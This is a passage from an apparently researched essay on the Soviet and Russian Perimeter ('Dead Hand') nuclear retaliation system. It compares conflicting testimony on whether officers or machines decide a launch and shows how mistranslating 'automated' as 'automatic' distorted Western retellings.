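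The missiles in the silos could then launch without any action by their regimental crews. Submarines and bombers probably received the signal as well, either directly or through relay stations, but they needed people on board to act on it. Kataev added that the plan assumed the silo missiles would be aimed at economic targets instead of enemy missiles, which might already have left their silos. Someone would have had to choose the new targets in advance, so the decision about what to hit, like the decision about whether to retaliate, was made partly before an attack.

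At least one test covered the last links in this chain. *The Dead Hand* (Smith 2009) reports that on 13 November 1984 a missile was launched from the Kapustin Yar test range, and about forty minutes later an R-36M, a heavy intercontinental missile, left its silo in Kazakhstan. The test is good evidence that a command missile could trigger a launch from far away, but it does not show who would have fired the command missile in a war.

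Sources disagree on when Perimeter entered service. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped perfect the system, puts it on combat duty in 1985. Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, while Kataev remembered the command missiles as "definitely operational by the early 1980s". The 1985 date best fits the test of November 1984. The defence ministry may have meant a later stage, and Kataev an earlier one. Smith reports that some former officials doubted whether the system was ever fully deployed.

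The same newspaper article calls Perimeter "partially automatic". A Russian engineer would simply have called it "automated", but an English reader would have learned less from that word.

### The automatic design

Soviet planners also considered a system that would not require anyone in the bunker to act. Writers often call it Dead Hand, but they also use that name for Perimeter, which is a different system.

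In the original plan for Perimeter, as *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes it, the leaders could activate the command post before an attack. This would start a program called the "combat algorithm". If no order to stop it arrived within a certain time, the command missiles would take off by themselves. The plan protected the leaders against a false alarm, since they could cancel the launch as long as they were alive and had a working line. But if the line broke, the missiles could take off even though the leaders were still alive.

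The rejected plan differed from the system the Soviet Union adopted mainly in the effect of silence from Moscow. Silence would have led to a launch under the plan unless somebody intervened, while in the adopted system it allowed the officers in the bunker to launch, and there was no launch unless they acted. Both versions had command missiles and needed activation from above.

According to the chapter, the planners rejected the automatic version because they judged it potentially dangerous, since nobody might be able to stop the algorithm once it was running. The danger was greatest in a crisis with damaged communications, the situation for which they had designed the automatic mode.

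The idea still had support in 1985. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* quotes an internal Central Committee document from that year by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's department for the military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a proposal he considered extremely important, for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". An enemy who knew the system was on would have less reason to try to kill the Soviet leadership first.

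Belyakov's complaint is probably the best evidence that the Soviet Union had no such system in 1985. He wrote it at the time, for colleagues who could have corrected him, and he would hardly have asked for something already in service. The complaint does not rule out an unused automatic mode somewhere in Perimeter's equipment, or later changes. Podvig concluded in 2025 that the leadership did not support the idea enough and that the command system "has never operated in this mode".

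Podvig translates Belyakov's phrase in the document as "fully automated", without printing the Russian, and a few lines later calls the same thing an "automatic Doomsday Machine". If Belyakov wrote avtomatizirovannaya, a senior Soviet official used the participle, with "fully" in front of it, for a system designed to work without people. Anyone who took "automated" as proof that a human made the decision would then have misunderstood him.

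Kataev and Korobushin told Hines something different, and neither mentioned officers who would decide in a bunker. Kataev described two ways of firing the command missiles. In one, the leaders gave a direct order. In the other, which he called "Dead Hand", a decision-maker at the centre unblocked a safety mechanism, handing control to automatic triggers beside each command missile, which sensors would then set off. Korobushin said of the "Dead Hand" he described that "there was no need for anyone to push a button".

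They were well placed to know, and their statements fit the rejected design in several respects. But Kataev remembered automatic triggers as operational years before Belyakov complained that they were missing, which is odd because the two men appear to have worked in the same department. Kataev may have been describing a plan or a test version, or the two may have had different systems in mind. Hines recorded both interviews in notes, not on tape, so the exact Russian words are not available.

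### What rests on one witness

Accounts of Perimeter draw on few independent sources. The 2001 chapter says that "almost no information" exists about Russian command and control, and it lists only a few sources, including two 1994 works by Yarynich and a 1995 book by the American specialist Bruce Blair. Podvig's 2025 paper cites Yarynich's 2003 book for the conditions of a preliminary command, nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Yarynich had worked on the system and is an excellent witness, but publications that repeat his conditions do not independently confirm them.

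Activation from above, the explosion sensors and the command missiles have the most support. Kataev and Korobushin confirmed all of them to Hines separately from Yarynich's published work, even though they disagreed with it about the bunker. The check for lost contact has less support. Kataev said only that he would expect the decision-makers to be dead by the time the missiles fired, which is an assumption about the situation, not a test the equipment performs.

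The evidence that Perimeter could bypass missile crews is fairly good, and people who disagree about almost everything else in the system agree that it could. Podvig has written in several places that the signal went directly to individual silos. Ryabikhin describes a system that could launch missiles even if the personnel of the missile units were dead. Korobushin's remark about the button also suggests this, and the 1984 test is consistent with it. The evidence does not include a design document, and it applies only to silos, not to submarines or aircraft.

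Podvig writes that the bunker officers' degree of autonomy is "unknown", so we cannot say whether they could refuse. He does conclude that, without an automatic mode, somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. That follows if the leadership rejected the automatic design, but it shows only that a person had to act, not what that person's orders were.

An officer might have been told to weigh the evidence and use his judgement, or to launch as soon as the equipment showed that the conditions were met. In the second case, his role would have been mainly to carry out a rule. He could still have refused, since nobody could force him to launch, just as nearly thirty command centres ignored a faulty alert order in the 1970s. But those centres were part of a working army and could ask each other what was happening, while the officers in the bunker would have had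 explosions on their displays and no one above them to ask.

The table shows who or what acts at each step in the ordinary chain and in the version of Perimeter that the Soviet Union seems to have put on duty. It leaves out the rejected automatic design, in which machines would also have carried out the third step.

| Step | Ordinary chain | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Machines: radars and satellites | Machines: sensors for nuclear explosions, and equipment that checks for lost contact |
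| Assessing | Both: computers set the threat level, officers and leaders judge it | Machines check the conditions; officers may judge them too, but how freely is unknown |
| Deciding | People: the General Secretary, with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | People: leaders authorise retaliation in advance, then officers in the bunker act; whether they could refuse is unknown |
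| Transmitting | Both: people issue the order, Signal and backup channels carry it automatically | Both: officers fire the command missiles, which broadcast the order automatically |
| Launching | Both: crews normally take part, and equipment fires the missile | Machines for missiles in silos; crews for submarines and bombers |

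## Conflicting testimony about Perimeter, 1992 to 2003

Most Western readers first heard of Perimeter on 8 October 1993. That day the New York Times carried a news report about a Russian "doomsday machine" and an opinion article by Bruce Blair, a nuclear specialist at the Brookings Institution and former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles. By then John Hines had spent ten months asking former Soviet officials about the system, but their answers did not come out until 1995. Some of those answers contradict Blair and one another.

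### Blair's article

Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that thousands of warheads could launch "automatically" if an attack killed or incapacitated the top nuclear commanders. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details. He named none of these people, so we cannot tell whether later witnesses were among them.

His account centers on the test of 13 November 1984. The General Staff began the exercise from a mock war room in Leningrad by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to order a launch on its own. Electronic devices would register a break in contact with the General Staff and any nuclear explosions nearby. The equipment would then put together a launch order and send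 it through a buried antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away, which would fire themselves.

The system Blair described still needed people. The General Staff had to activate it, and a "small team" had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". He called the rest "totally automated", using the word in its everyday English sense for parts that a Russian engineer would have called automatic.

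Blair did not explain what the procedures were or what would happen if the team failed to carry them out. "Mechanical" suggests that the team had nothing to decide, but Blair, a former Minuteman officer, would have known that turning a launch key is also mechanical and that a crew can hold up a launch by not turning it. Since he thought the team needed to be there, the system he described probably could not fire without it.

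He also compared the system with the American practice of authorising commanders in advance to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions. He thought the American version had less gadgetry and gave more people the authority to launch. His comparison puts the Russian equipment in the role of the American officers, so he can't have thought that the team had much discretion.

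The test supports only part of Blair's description. The missile it set off was launched from a silo, but Blair wrote that missiles on trucks would also fire without their crews.

*Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993), an early account in the London newspaper The Independent, described the bunker, the sensors and the command missiles, but left out the team inside the bunker. Cornwell concluded that, if Blair was right, nobody in Russia could reverse a sensor's mistake. Blair's article does not support this conclusion, because the system it describes has people in the bunker and also requires a break in contact with the General Staff. Cornwell reported that other specialists consulted by the New York Times thought the theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

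### Yarynich's reply

Valery Yarynich, the colonel who had helped perfect the system, replied in the New York Times early in 1994, stressing the human safeguard. He returned to the subject in a 2003 book, which Podvig used as his source for the conditions under which Perimeter could fire.

Blair's article describes nearly the same conditions. The "fail deadly" message is his version of the advance authorisation, although it comes from the General Staff and he does not mention a political leader. His electronic devices check for explosions and for a break in contact. The two men therefore seem to have agreed on most of what the machines did, but they disagreed about the few people in the bunker, whom Blair treated as operators and Yarynich as a safeguard.

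Both descriptions could fit the same crew, since an officer who only carries out a rule might still notice a faulty signal.

Unlike Blair, Yarynich knew the system from the inside, but he was hardly neutral. He was still calling Perimeter "very, very nice" in 2009, according to History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, and his fondness for it may well have led him to play up its safeguards.

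### Four Soviet witnesses

Hines did his interviews for BDM, a contractor studying Soviet strategy for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the interview records, and Hines also included them in his thesis. Four of the former officials he interviewed talked about launching missiles automatically.

Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had spent ten years as first deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, was the first to bring up Perimeter, on 10 December 1992. OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, another version of the interview records, states that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, had recommended him as a source.

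Hines had asked Korobushin about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy document that suggested striking Soviet leaders and command posts early in a war. Korobushin replied that such a strike would have been futile. He said Russia had a system, which he called Mertvaya ruka ("Dead Hand"), that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all its leaders and nuclear command centres. Once light, radioactivity and air pressure had triggered the system, he said, nobody would need to push a button.

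Taken literally, this rules out officers in a bunker, since their bunker would be a command centre too. But Korobushin was explaining to an American why an attack on the Soviet leadership could not have worked, and Hines recalled that he spoke "somewhat spontaneously and with anger". He had a motive to make retaliation sound inevitable. Soviet officials often made it sound that way, for example by threatening to answer a single American nuclear weapon with their full force. Another of the four witnesses admitted that this threat was propaganda and that the leadership would have met to discuss what to do.

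That witness was Colonel General Andriian Danilevich, who spoke to Hines on tape four days after Korobushin. Danilevich had served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and had directed the writing of its top-secret three-volume work on strategy. He confirmed that the Soviet Union had built a system of command missiles, and said the Americans had one first. He said Soviet planners had also considered a system that would guarantee retaliation after the leaders and command centres were gone. "Automation is automation," he remarked, and said they had rejected the system because it could start a nuclear war by accident.

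The transcriber could not make out one phrase in this answer and guessed, with a question mark, that Danilevich had said the idea was "not being realized". The guess is probably right, because Danilevich went on to say that the idea "was rejected".

Vitalii Kataev advised the head of the Central Committee's defence-industry department from 1967 to 1985. In June 1993 he agreed with Korobushin, telling Hines about the automatic triggers beside the command missiles. Hines understood both men to mean that the triggers were still in service.

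Kataev's support is weaker evidence than it seems, because Korobushin told Hines about the system during an interview in Kataev's office, and Kataev took part. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately, since interviewees might intimidate one another or influence one another's answers, but those who helped arrange an interview sometimes insisted on joining it.

In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of TsNIIMash, the leading Soviet research institute for missiles, from 1976 to 1992, contradicted both of them. He said that he and his staff had designed the Dead Hand trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, to fire the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Soviet engineers had good reason to look for a more reliable way to retaliate. Kalashnikov, the missile tester, had calculated that the country could launch only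 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack, and the institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces had estimated 10 percent.

The director of the institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved the design, but Akhromeev turned it down. As a result, Surikov said, the trigger "was never realized". He said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines nine months earlier that the system existed.

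Hines and colleagues place this rejection after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. That timing would fit Belyakov's 1985 complaint that officials had neglected such a proposal, but it is harder to reconcile with Kataev's memory of a working system in the early 1980s.

| Witness | Former post | Command missiles | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Responsible for control systems, Strategic Rocket Forces | In place in 1992 | In place in 1992, but switched off outside a crisis |
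| Danilevich | Strategist on the General Staff | Built | Considered and rejected |
| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Operational by the early 1980s | One of two ways of firing them |
| Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile institute | Did not say whether they entered service | Designed, then rejected by Akhromeev |

Rank and reputation do not show whose account is correct. Iurii Kirshin, a retired general, told Hines that Korobushin had great technical knowledge but would not necessarily have known the context of his orders. Kirshin thought Danilevich would be among the best-informed officers on strategy. But whether a trigger was beside a missile silo is a technical question, and one would expect Korobushin to know more about that.

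Surikov is perhaps the most persuasive of the four. An engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and he could say who had approved it and who had stopped it. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command missiles. He thought the institute had designed the automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype, but he was not sure that anyone had ever fully deployed it.

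### Whether interpreters changed the words

Hines, who had studied advanced Russian at a US Army institute in Germany, asked the questions in Russian himself, and the records list no interpreter for any of these four interviews. The witnesses' disagreement therefore probably did not come from an interpreter confusing "automated" with "automatic".

The wording could still have changed when the answers were written up in English. Hines and colleagues say Ellis Mishulovich prepared the record of Korobushin's interview from notes, and they do not list him as present. They print the Russian for a few expressions, such as Mertvaya ruka, but not for "automatic" or "automated". The Russian they do print is not entirely reliable. Their version of the interview gives Korobushin's term for selective nuclear strikes as vybornye udary, which would normally mean "elective strikes", while Hines's thesis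 has the more natural vyborochnye.

Hines also used the two English adjectives interchangeably. Within a few lines of his thesis, he calls the same device an "automatic trigger mechanism", an "automated launch system", and a trigger that was "not completely automatic" because somebody had to activate it first. This is normal in English, but it means readers can't tell from his adjectives which Russian word a witness chose.

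The Russian originals of the interviews and of the conversations behind Blair's article are not public, so nobody can show that a translation error occurred in either.

A translation error would not explain much in any case, because the three men disagree about whether the trigger existed. If we replace every "automatic" in the English records with "automated", Korobushin still says that nobody needs to push a button, Danilevich that planners rejected the idea, and Surikov that the trigger never came into being.

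### One name for several designs

The testimony also conflicts on what the name "Dead Hand" refers to. Korobushin used it for a whole system, from the sensors to the missiles. Kataev used it for only one of two mechanisms for firing the command missiles, and Surikov used it for a trigger that never went into service. Danilevich accepted that the command missiles existed but said "we called our system something different".

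Hines may have spread the name himself without meaning to. Korobushin was the first to tell him about the system, and Hines then used "Dead Hand" in his questions to each of the other three. They answered about whatever they took him to mean. None of the four is on record as using the name Perimeter in these answers, which might have shown who was talking about the system on duty and who was talking about a proposal. (Nor did Blair use it. In his article the "dead hand" is a figure of speech for the destroyed leadership, whereas Cornwell wrote that Russian commanders knew the system by that name.)

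This explanation best fits the surviving wording of the interviews. If Korobushin meant the system on duty and Surikov meant his own rejected trigger, Korobushin could truthfully say that Dead Hand existed and Surikov that it did not. Danilevich's interview supports this explanation because he distinguished the two systems himself. He said that "they built this system with missiles", and later that the automatic idea "was not developed in practice".

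However, this explanation requires a loose reading of Korobushin's remark about the button. Perhaps he meant that no leader would have to push one, which is a natural reply to a question about killing leaders. If Surikov was right that Korobushin had personally advised against the automatic trigger, Korobushin is unlikely to have confused that trigger with the system that was built. He more likely described the real system in terms meant to impress an American.

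### Different steps of the launch

Some of the contradictions shrink once we identify which step a speaker meant. Danilevich ended his list of the ways a launch order could reach the forces with "the system of automatic missiles", though a few minutes earlier he had said that the automatic idea was too dangerous to build. He was probably referring to the transmitting step and calling the missiles automatic because they broadcast the order by themselves once in flight. The idea he rejected was a machine that would make the launch decision.

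Danilevich was less clear about who would fire the command missiles. In the English transcript, he says that after a nuclear strike "a missile was launched", but not who or what launched it. Hines pointed out that in the American system someone had to push a button to send up the rocket. "Yes, that's right," Danilevich answered, and added that the signal then went out automatically. He may have been agreeing about the American system, or saying that the Soviet one worked the same way.

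Blair and Yarynich's quarrel in the New York Times also arose mostly because they were describing different steps. Blair mainly described how the equipment would detect an attack, pass on the order and launch the missiles, and he and Yarynich disagreed little about those steps. Yarynich was concerned with the moment before the command missiles took off, when somebody in the bunker still had to act. Blair's article also mentioned that person, but only in half a sentence.

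Kataev and Surikov described the same arrangement, but their accounts cannot both be right. Both described sensors that would fire the command missiles without further human action, which is the deciding step, and both called this arrangement Dead Hand or accepted the name. Kataev spoke of it as part of a working system, while Surikov said that Akhromeev had stopped it. Kataev was probably wrong, since Danilevich's taped interview and Belyakov's complaint of 1985 both support Surikov.

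## How Western retellings made the system automatic, 2007 to 2026

In 1993 Blair wrote that Russian warheads could launch "automatically". In 2007 the journalist Ron Rosenbaum quoted him using a weaker term, saying that the system ensured "semi-automatic retaliation". Rosenbaum pointed out that this was very different from a totally automatic doomsday device, but many later writers left out the "semi-".

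Part of the human role may have been lost from the account even before 1993. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, names Yarynich as Blair's source but doesn't explain how he knows. If he is right, Colonel Yarynich was answering an article based on his own information when he stressed the human safeguard in 1994, and that safeguard was reduced to half a sentence before the article was printed.

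### From the accounts of 2009 to their summaries

Two American journalists brought Perimeter to a wide public in 2009, and both described people as part of the system. One of them, David Hoffman of the Washington Post, published *The Dead Hand*, a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of the arms race. He explained in a radio interview that three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker would have had to decide whether to launch the command missiles. He said Soviet planners had once drawn up a machine that would launch without any human action, but had thought it crazy. Yet an online encyclopedia's entry on his book says that it describes Russia's "automatic nuclear-control system".

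The other journalist, Nicholas Thompson, wrote about Perimeter for Wired magazine after talking at length with Yarynich. A few weeks later, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) retold Thompson's story in four steps. In the last step, the program concludes that the time has come to retaliate. The report adds only afterwards that the machine "wasn't totally automatic and computerized", so a reader who stopped one sentence earlier would have thought that the computer decides by itself.

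The headline encouraged the same impression by using the phrase "doomsday machine". The American analyst Herman Kahn explored the doomsday machine in 1960 as an automatic device, so the phrase contradicts a text that describes people in the system. History News Network also used the phrase in a 2009 headline.

Some later summaries repeated the headline's version without the correction. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) ends with background on Perimeter, which "would automatically trigger" launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles "in case of a nuclear attack on Russia". The links printed with it include Thompson's article, from which ABC News had learned that Perimeter wasn't totally automatic.

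Western retellings also changed Yarynich's testimony. A March 2026 article on the British entertainment site LADbible, *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*, reports that he told Wired the system would guarantee "an automatic Soviet response". But he had been arguing since 1994 that people in the bunker kept it from being automatic.

Early mistakes on reference sites are hard to remove because the sites copy from one another. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, calls Perimeter an "automatic nuclear weapons-control system" that can "automatically trigger" launches. The wording comes from Wikipedia, whose editors have since removed both phrases from the article's opening. The current Wikipedia article says that accounts differ on whether a human must approve the launch and that newer sources suggest one must.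 Further down, though, it still describes a "mostly automatic" system that can decide on a strike by itself.

Headlines probably caused much of the misreading. An editor who needs a ten-word headline will first cut a long qualification such as "once the leaders have switched it on, and if the officers act." In the headline of Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the Soviets "tasked an AI" with mutual destruction, but in the book excerpt below it, a low-ranking bunker officer decides whether to launch. A short account can still be accurate. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the system "semiautomated" and mentions the three officers in the next sentence.

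The retellings go wrong in four main ways, and only one of them is mainly a matter of translation.

| Mistake | Correct reading | Role of translation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "automatic" for avtomatizirovannaya | People and machines run the system together; the word does not show who decides | Direct cause |
| Using "Dead Hand" for two designs | Somebody in the bunker had to act in the version put on duty, but not in the rejected one | Small, since the Russian name is just as ambiguous |
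| Treating Perimeter as always armed | Leaders switch it on in a crisis | None that can be traced |
| Reading "without leaders" as "without people" | Officers act in place of leaders who are dead or out of reach | Small, though the word "system" can mislead |

### The wrong word

The Polish magazine Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (27 April 2011) reported that Russia's missile forces were introducing the fourth generation of their "automatyczny" (automatic) command system. Two paragraphs later, it gave the full Russian name behind the initials ASBU in Polish spelling, and the first word was "awtomatizirowannaja" (automated). The article could have translated this correctly as "zautomatyzowany", the matching Polish participle and the usual word for military command systems.

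DefenceTalk, an English-language defence news site, reported the same programme correctly. It quoted an interview in the newspaper Izvestia in which Sergey Karakayev, the head of the missile forces, discussed "fourth generation automated control systems" with triple-redundant communications.

The adjective affects how a reader understands the rest of Altair's article. According to the magazine, the new system passes on orders, exchanges information and checks the readiness of individual missiles and launchers. It can also take account of changed war plans in real time, assign new targets to missiles, and bypass intermediate command posts by sending data to the launchers over satellite links. "Assign new targets" sounds as though a machine picks them if the system is called automatic, but if it is called automated, the phrase more naturally means that staff choose the targets and the equipment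 delivers the new data within moments.

Altair also used "automatic" correctly, to describe how the equipment finds its own faults. Fault-finding is an automatic function of an automated system, but a Polish reader could not have seen the difference because the article used the same adjective for both.

The encyclopedia that corrected its opening on Perimeter has a similar error in its entry on the Cheget, the Russian nuclear briefcase. The entry calls Kazbek an "automatic system" for command and control. The word is especially misleading here because Kazbek's main purpose is to connect the leaders so that they can decide.

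Replacing "automatic" with "automated" corrects the translation but may not make the distinction clear to English readers, because even specialists use the two English words loosely. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes an "automated mode" in which the system needs "no further human input" once the preliminary command has gone out. In the next paragraph he calls this "automatic mode". His meaning is clear from the context, but a reader who applied the Russian definitions would take "automated mode" to mean one that still needs human input.

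### One name for two designs

LADbible recognizes that there were two designs. It describes Dead Hand as a "fully automated retaliation system" that Russia once had, and Perimeter as a "semi-automated" one, with people in bunkers, that Russia still has. But Soviet leaders turned down the proposal for an automatic system and, on the best evidence, never put one on duty.

More often, writers merge the two. Peck's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, first published by the American magazine The National Interest, describes a system "known as 'Perimeter' or 'Dead Hand'" that would launch missiles automatically, "without the need for a human to push the button". This is very close to what Korobushin told Hines in 1992, and Peck may have got it from there, directly or indirectly. He gave the name of the system on duty to a description that better fits the rejected design.

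The Russian name, Mertvaya ruka, is no clearer than the English "Dead Hand", so a better translation would not have helped. Writers have to say which design they mean. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) does this well by distinguishing the automatic version that planners dropped from the one they deployed, which launches its command missiles only on a human order.

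Podvig now uses "Dead Hand" more broadly still, for the whole Soviet and Russian approach to retaliation, including early warning, the preliminary command and the reserve command posts. In his usage, Perimeter is only one of several channels for sending the order. This is a sensible way to describe the system, but it gives the name a third meaning.

### A system that is normally off

The Moscow Times sentence gives one condition for a launch, a nuclear attack on Russia. It leaves out the officers in the bunker, the leaders' activation of the system and the loss of contact with those leaders. A reader would naturally picture a machine that has been armed since the 1980s.

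Leaving out activation affects an estimate of risk because it removes one of the conditions for an accidental launch through Perimeter. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Barrett drew a fault tree for such a launch, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to produce it. The events, all of which have to happen, include a crisis between Russia and the United States, a Russian decision to activate Perimeter, false signs of a nuclear attack, and an operator who lets the launch proceed.

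Suppose, with invented numbers, that Perimeter is on 5 percent of the time, that false signs are equally likely at any time, and that the operator refuses to act on half of them. An analyst who left out both the need to activate the system and the operator would overestimate the risk by a factor of 40. Barrett points out that if Russia kept the system on in calm periods, some risk of a launch on false signs would remain even if no crisis ever occurred.

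In September 2026 a new word, "reactivated", made this harder to follow. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presented an investigation by the Danish outlet with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. The reporters went through more than two million procurement documents. These showed that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable, for a command bunker officially named Object 1335, under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals.

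Other outlets repeated the idea. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language summary of the Sunday Times story (2026) says President Putin is reviving a Cold War programme for retaliatory strikes on the West, although it also quotes Podvig's description of Perimeter as essentially a communication system.

Podvig objected that the system could not have been reactivated because it had never been deactivated. He is probably right, since a chronology of the site's military unit, which the Dossier Center found on a poster, shows that the site had been operating for some time. Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but sees no sign that it changed the principles of the command system.

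"Activate" can mean putting the bunker in service, with a crew on duty and working equipment, or switching on the arrangement for retaliating without the leaders. The bunker can be in service while that arrangement stays off. Danwatch and Podvig were arguing about whether the bunker had been in service. Readers may wrongly conclude from "reactivated" that Putin has armed Russia's Dead Hand, or from "never deactivated" that it has been armed all along. Podvig writes that the leaders would normally issue the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected a missile attack.

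The purchases don't show whether an officer or a computer decides, because a bunker needs as much steel and cable either way.

### Without leaders and without people

Near the start of his RAND paper, Barrett introduces Dead Hand as "an automated system" that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". This description could fit a system with officers in it, because it rules out only national leaders' oversight and the commands they would give during the attack. A hurried reader could still take it to mean a launch with nobody involved, especially since the word "automated" comes first.

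Eight pages later, Barrett writes that a human operator in a hardened underground facility would make the final decision, and that the system is usually off. A journalist who quoted only the introduction would miss both points. In his fault tree, Barrett describes the operator's role a little differently, as "letting Perimeter launch proceed". This wording suggests that the launch is already under way and goes ahead unless someone stops it, as in the rejected Soviet design, whereas in the text nothing happens until the operator decides. Barrett probably didn't intend the difference.

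"Delegation" is a clearer word for launching without leaders. *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, from GPAX, a peace committee of the US Green Party, reproduces a passage from Daniel Ellsberg's book about American nuclear planning. In it, despite the book's title, Ellsberg calls Dead Hand a "system of delegation" and compares it with the secret American practice of giving commanders advance authority to fire.

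The introduction to a 2024 interview with Theodore Postol, a weapons specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeats his guess about automatic launch but omits his guess about delegated authority, which could have involved people. The Slovak newspaper Standard published the interview as *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead* and asked him about Russian plans to launch quickly. Postol replied that he did not know for sure, but guessed that there was "pre-delegated authority of some kind" and that missiles could launch automatically under strict conditions. The introduction calls it "likely" that Russia has "an automated nuclear launch retaliation system". That did not exaggerate his confidence very much, since he later said that Russia would "almost certainly" switch to automated launch if its radars detected something coming from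 the south.

Some of the boldest claims appeared after the 2026 investigation. Golovan's (2026) headline in the Greek aviation magazine Ptisi referred to launching intercontinental missiles "without human intervention". Khodorkovsky wrote in his subtitle that Russia "can now retaliate without human involvement", although he explains in the text that the leaders would first have to put the system into the right mode.

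These claims have a better basis than the Moscow Times had in 2020. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade of Object 1335, wrote that the system could work "both in automated and in automatic mode". He used both Russian words together, so the distinction can't be a translator's mistake. According to Podvig, the system already had this capability in the 1980s, although the Soviet command did not operate it that way. If Khalin is right, "without human intervention" may accurately describe the last decision in automatic mode, but not the whole process, which still begins with a human decision to activate the system.

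Russian journalists, writing in Russian, have made similar claims. Esina (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, called Perimeter a system of "automatic" (avtomaticheskogo) nuclear retaliation. Life.ru's *Avtomatika Sudnogo dnya* (2026), a tabloid article whose title means "Doomsday Automatics", has a section headed "the machine strikes without an order". Both articles were reacting to the Western investigation, so some of their wording may have come back into Russian from English or Danish. But Esina also used "automatic", rather than the separate Russian word for "automated", when she described the system's Cold War origins in her own words.

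The Russian word for "system" can mislead English readers even without the adjective. Tyulyubaeva (2026), on the website of the state news channel Vesti, quoted Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok as saying that Perimeter would set the nuclear forces in motion if contact with the leadership was lost and the enemy had already struck. An English reader will probably imagine a machine doing this. Under the Russian standard, however, an automated system includes its personnel, so his sentence would be true even if an officer had to fire every command missile by hand. Khodarenok did not mention officers and may not have had them in mind.

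### Automatic in effect

A writer who knew all this could still call the system automatic by arguing that the officers would make no difference. Podvig comes close to this view, though he has spent twenty years correcting people who think Perimeter launches by itself. If the purpose of a command post is to send the order once certain conditions hold, he asks, does it really matter whether an operator turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal from the light goes straight to the key's circuit? If people act automatically, he adds, it may not matter that they are in the loop.

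Barrett's paper partly supports this. In one of his scenarios, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon in Moscow during a crisis. The officer in the bunker feels the blast, sees that the sensors have registered a nuclear explosion and cannot reach headquarters. He then has an hour in which he can launch, but he cannot get any more information.

An hour might do little to help an isolated officer with a few instruments identify the cause of an explosion. In October 1990 an asteroid exploded above the Pacific, and American satellites at first recorded it as a possible nuclear event. The US Defense Department needed several months to establish what it was.

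But most of the retellings do not argue that the officers' role is a formality. A writer who thought so would normally mention the officers and explain why. Blair did some of this in 1993, when he wrote of a small team carrying out "mechanical procedures", which gave his readers enough information to disagree with him. Peck and the Moscow Times did not mention any officers. Peck's claim that no human needs to push the button is about how the equipment works, and being certain that a human would push it does not make the claim true.

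Podvig himself also claims less than "the system is automatic". He says the difference between the two modes is not particularly large for a reserve command post. He worries more about automation at an earlier stage, when people assess the warning of an attack and the leaders issue the preliminary command. In his account, even a fully automatic bunker could do nothing until the leaders had issued that command.

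The bunker officers would matter most if the signals were false. In a real attack, an obedient officer and a circuit would both send the launch order, perhaps a few minutes apart. After a single explosion in Moscow, the circuit would still send it, but an officer might wonder why an enemy had fired only one warhead. Podvig himself recalls officers who ignored a mistaken alert order in the 1970s, although those in the bunker would be more isolated. Calling the system automatic in effect means predicting what the bunker officers would do, and nobody has published their orders.

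## Russian commanders on automation and artificial intelligence, 2011 to 2026

The orders for the officers in the Perimeter bunker are secret, but the commanders of Russia's missile forces and early-warning network have said publicly which jobs they leave to machines. Colonel General Sergey Karakayev, the head of the missile forces, drew the Russian distinction most clearly when he said that the system for delivering combat orders is automated but not automatic. He also rejected the idea that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) would lead Russia to give up its duty shifts, the crews who take turns at the command posts.

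### Karakayev's two words

Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) surveys Russian writing on AI and nuclear forces. Study notes of the same title on Knowt, a website for students, summarise the survey and paraphrase Karakayev in English, but omit the date of his remarks and the original Russian. Karakayev must have spoken before Shakirov's report came out on 13 November 2023.

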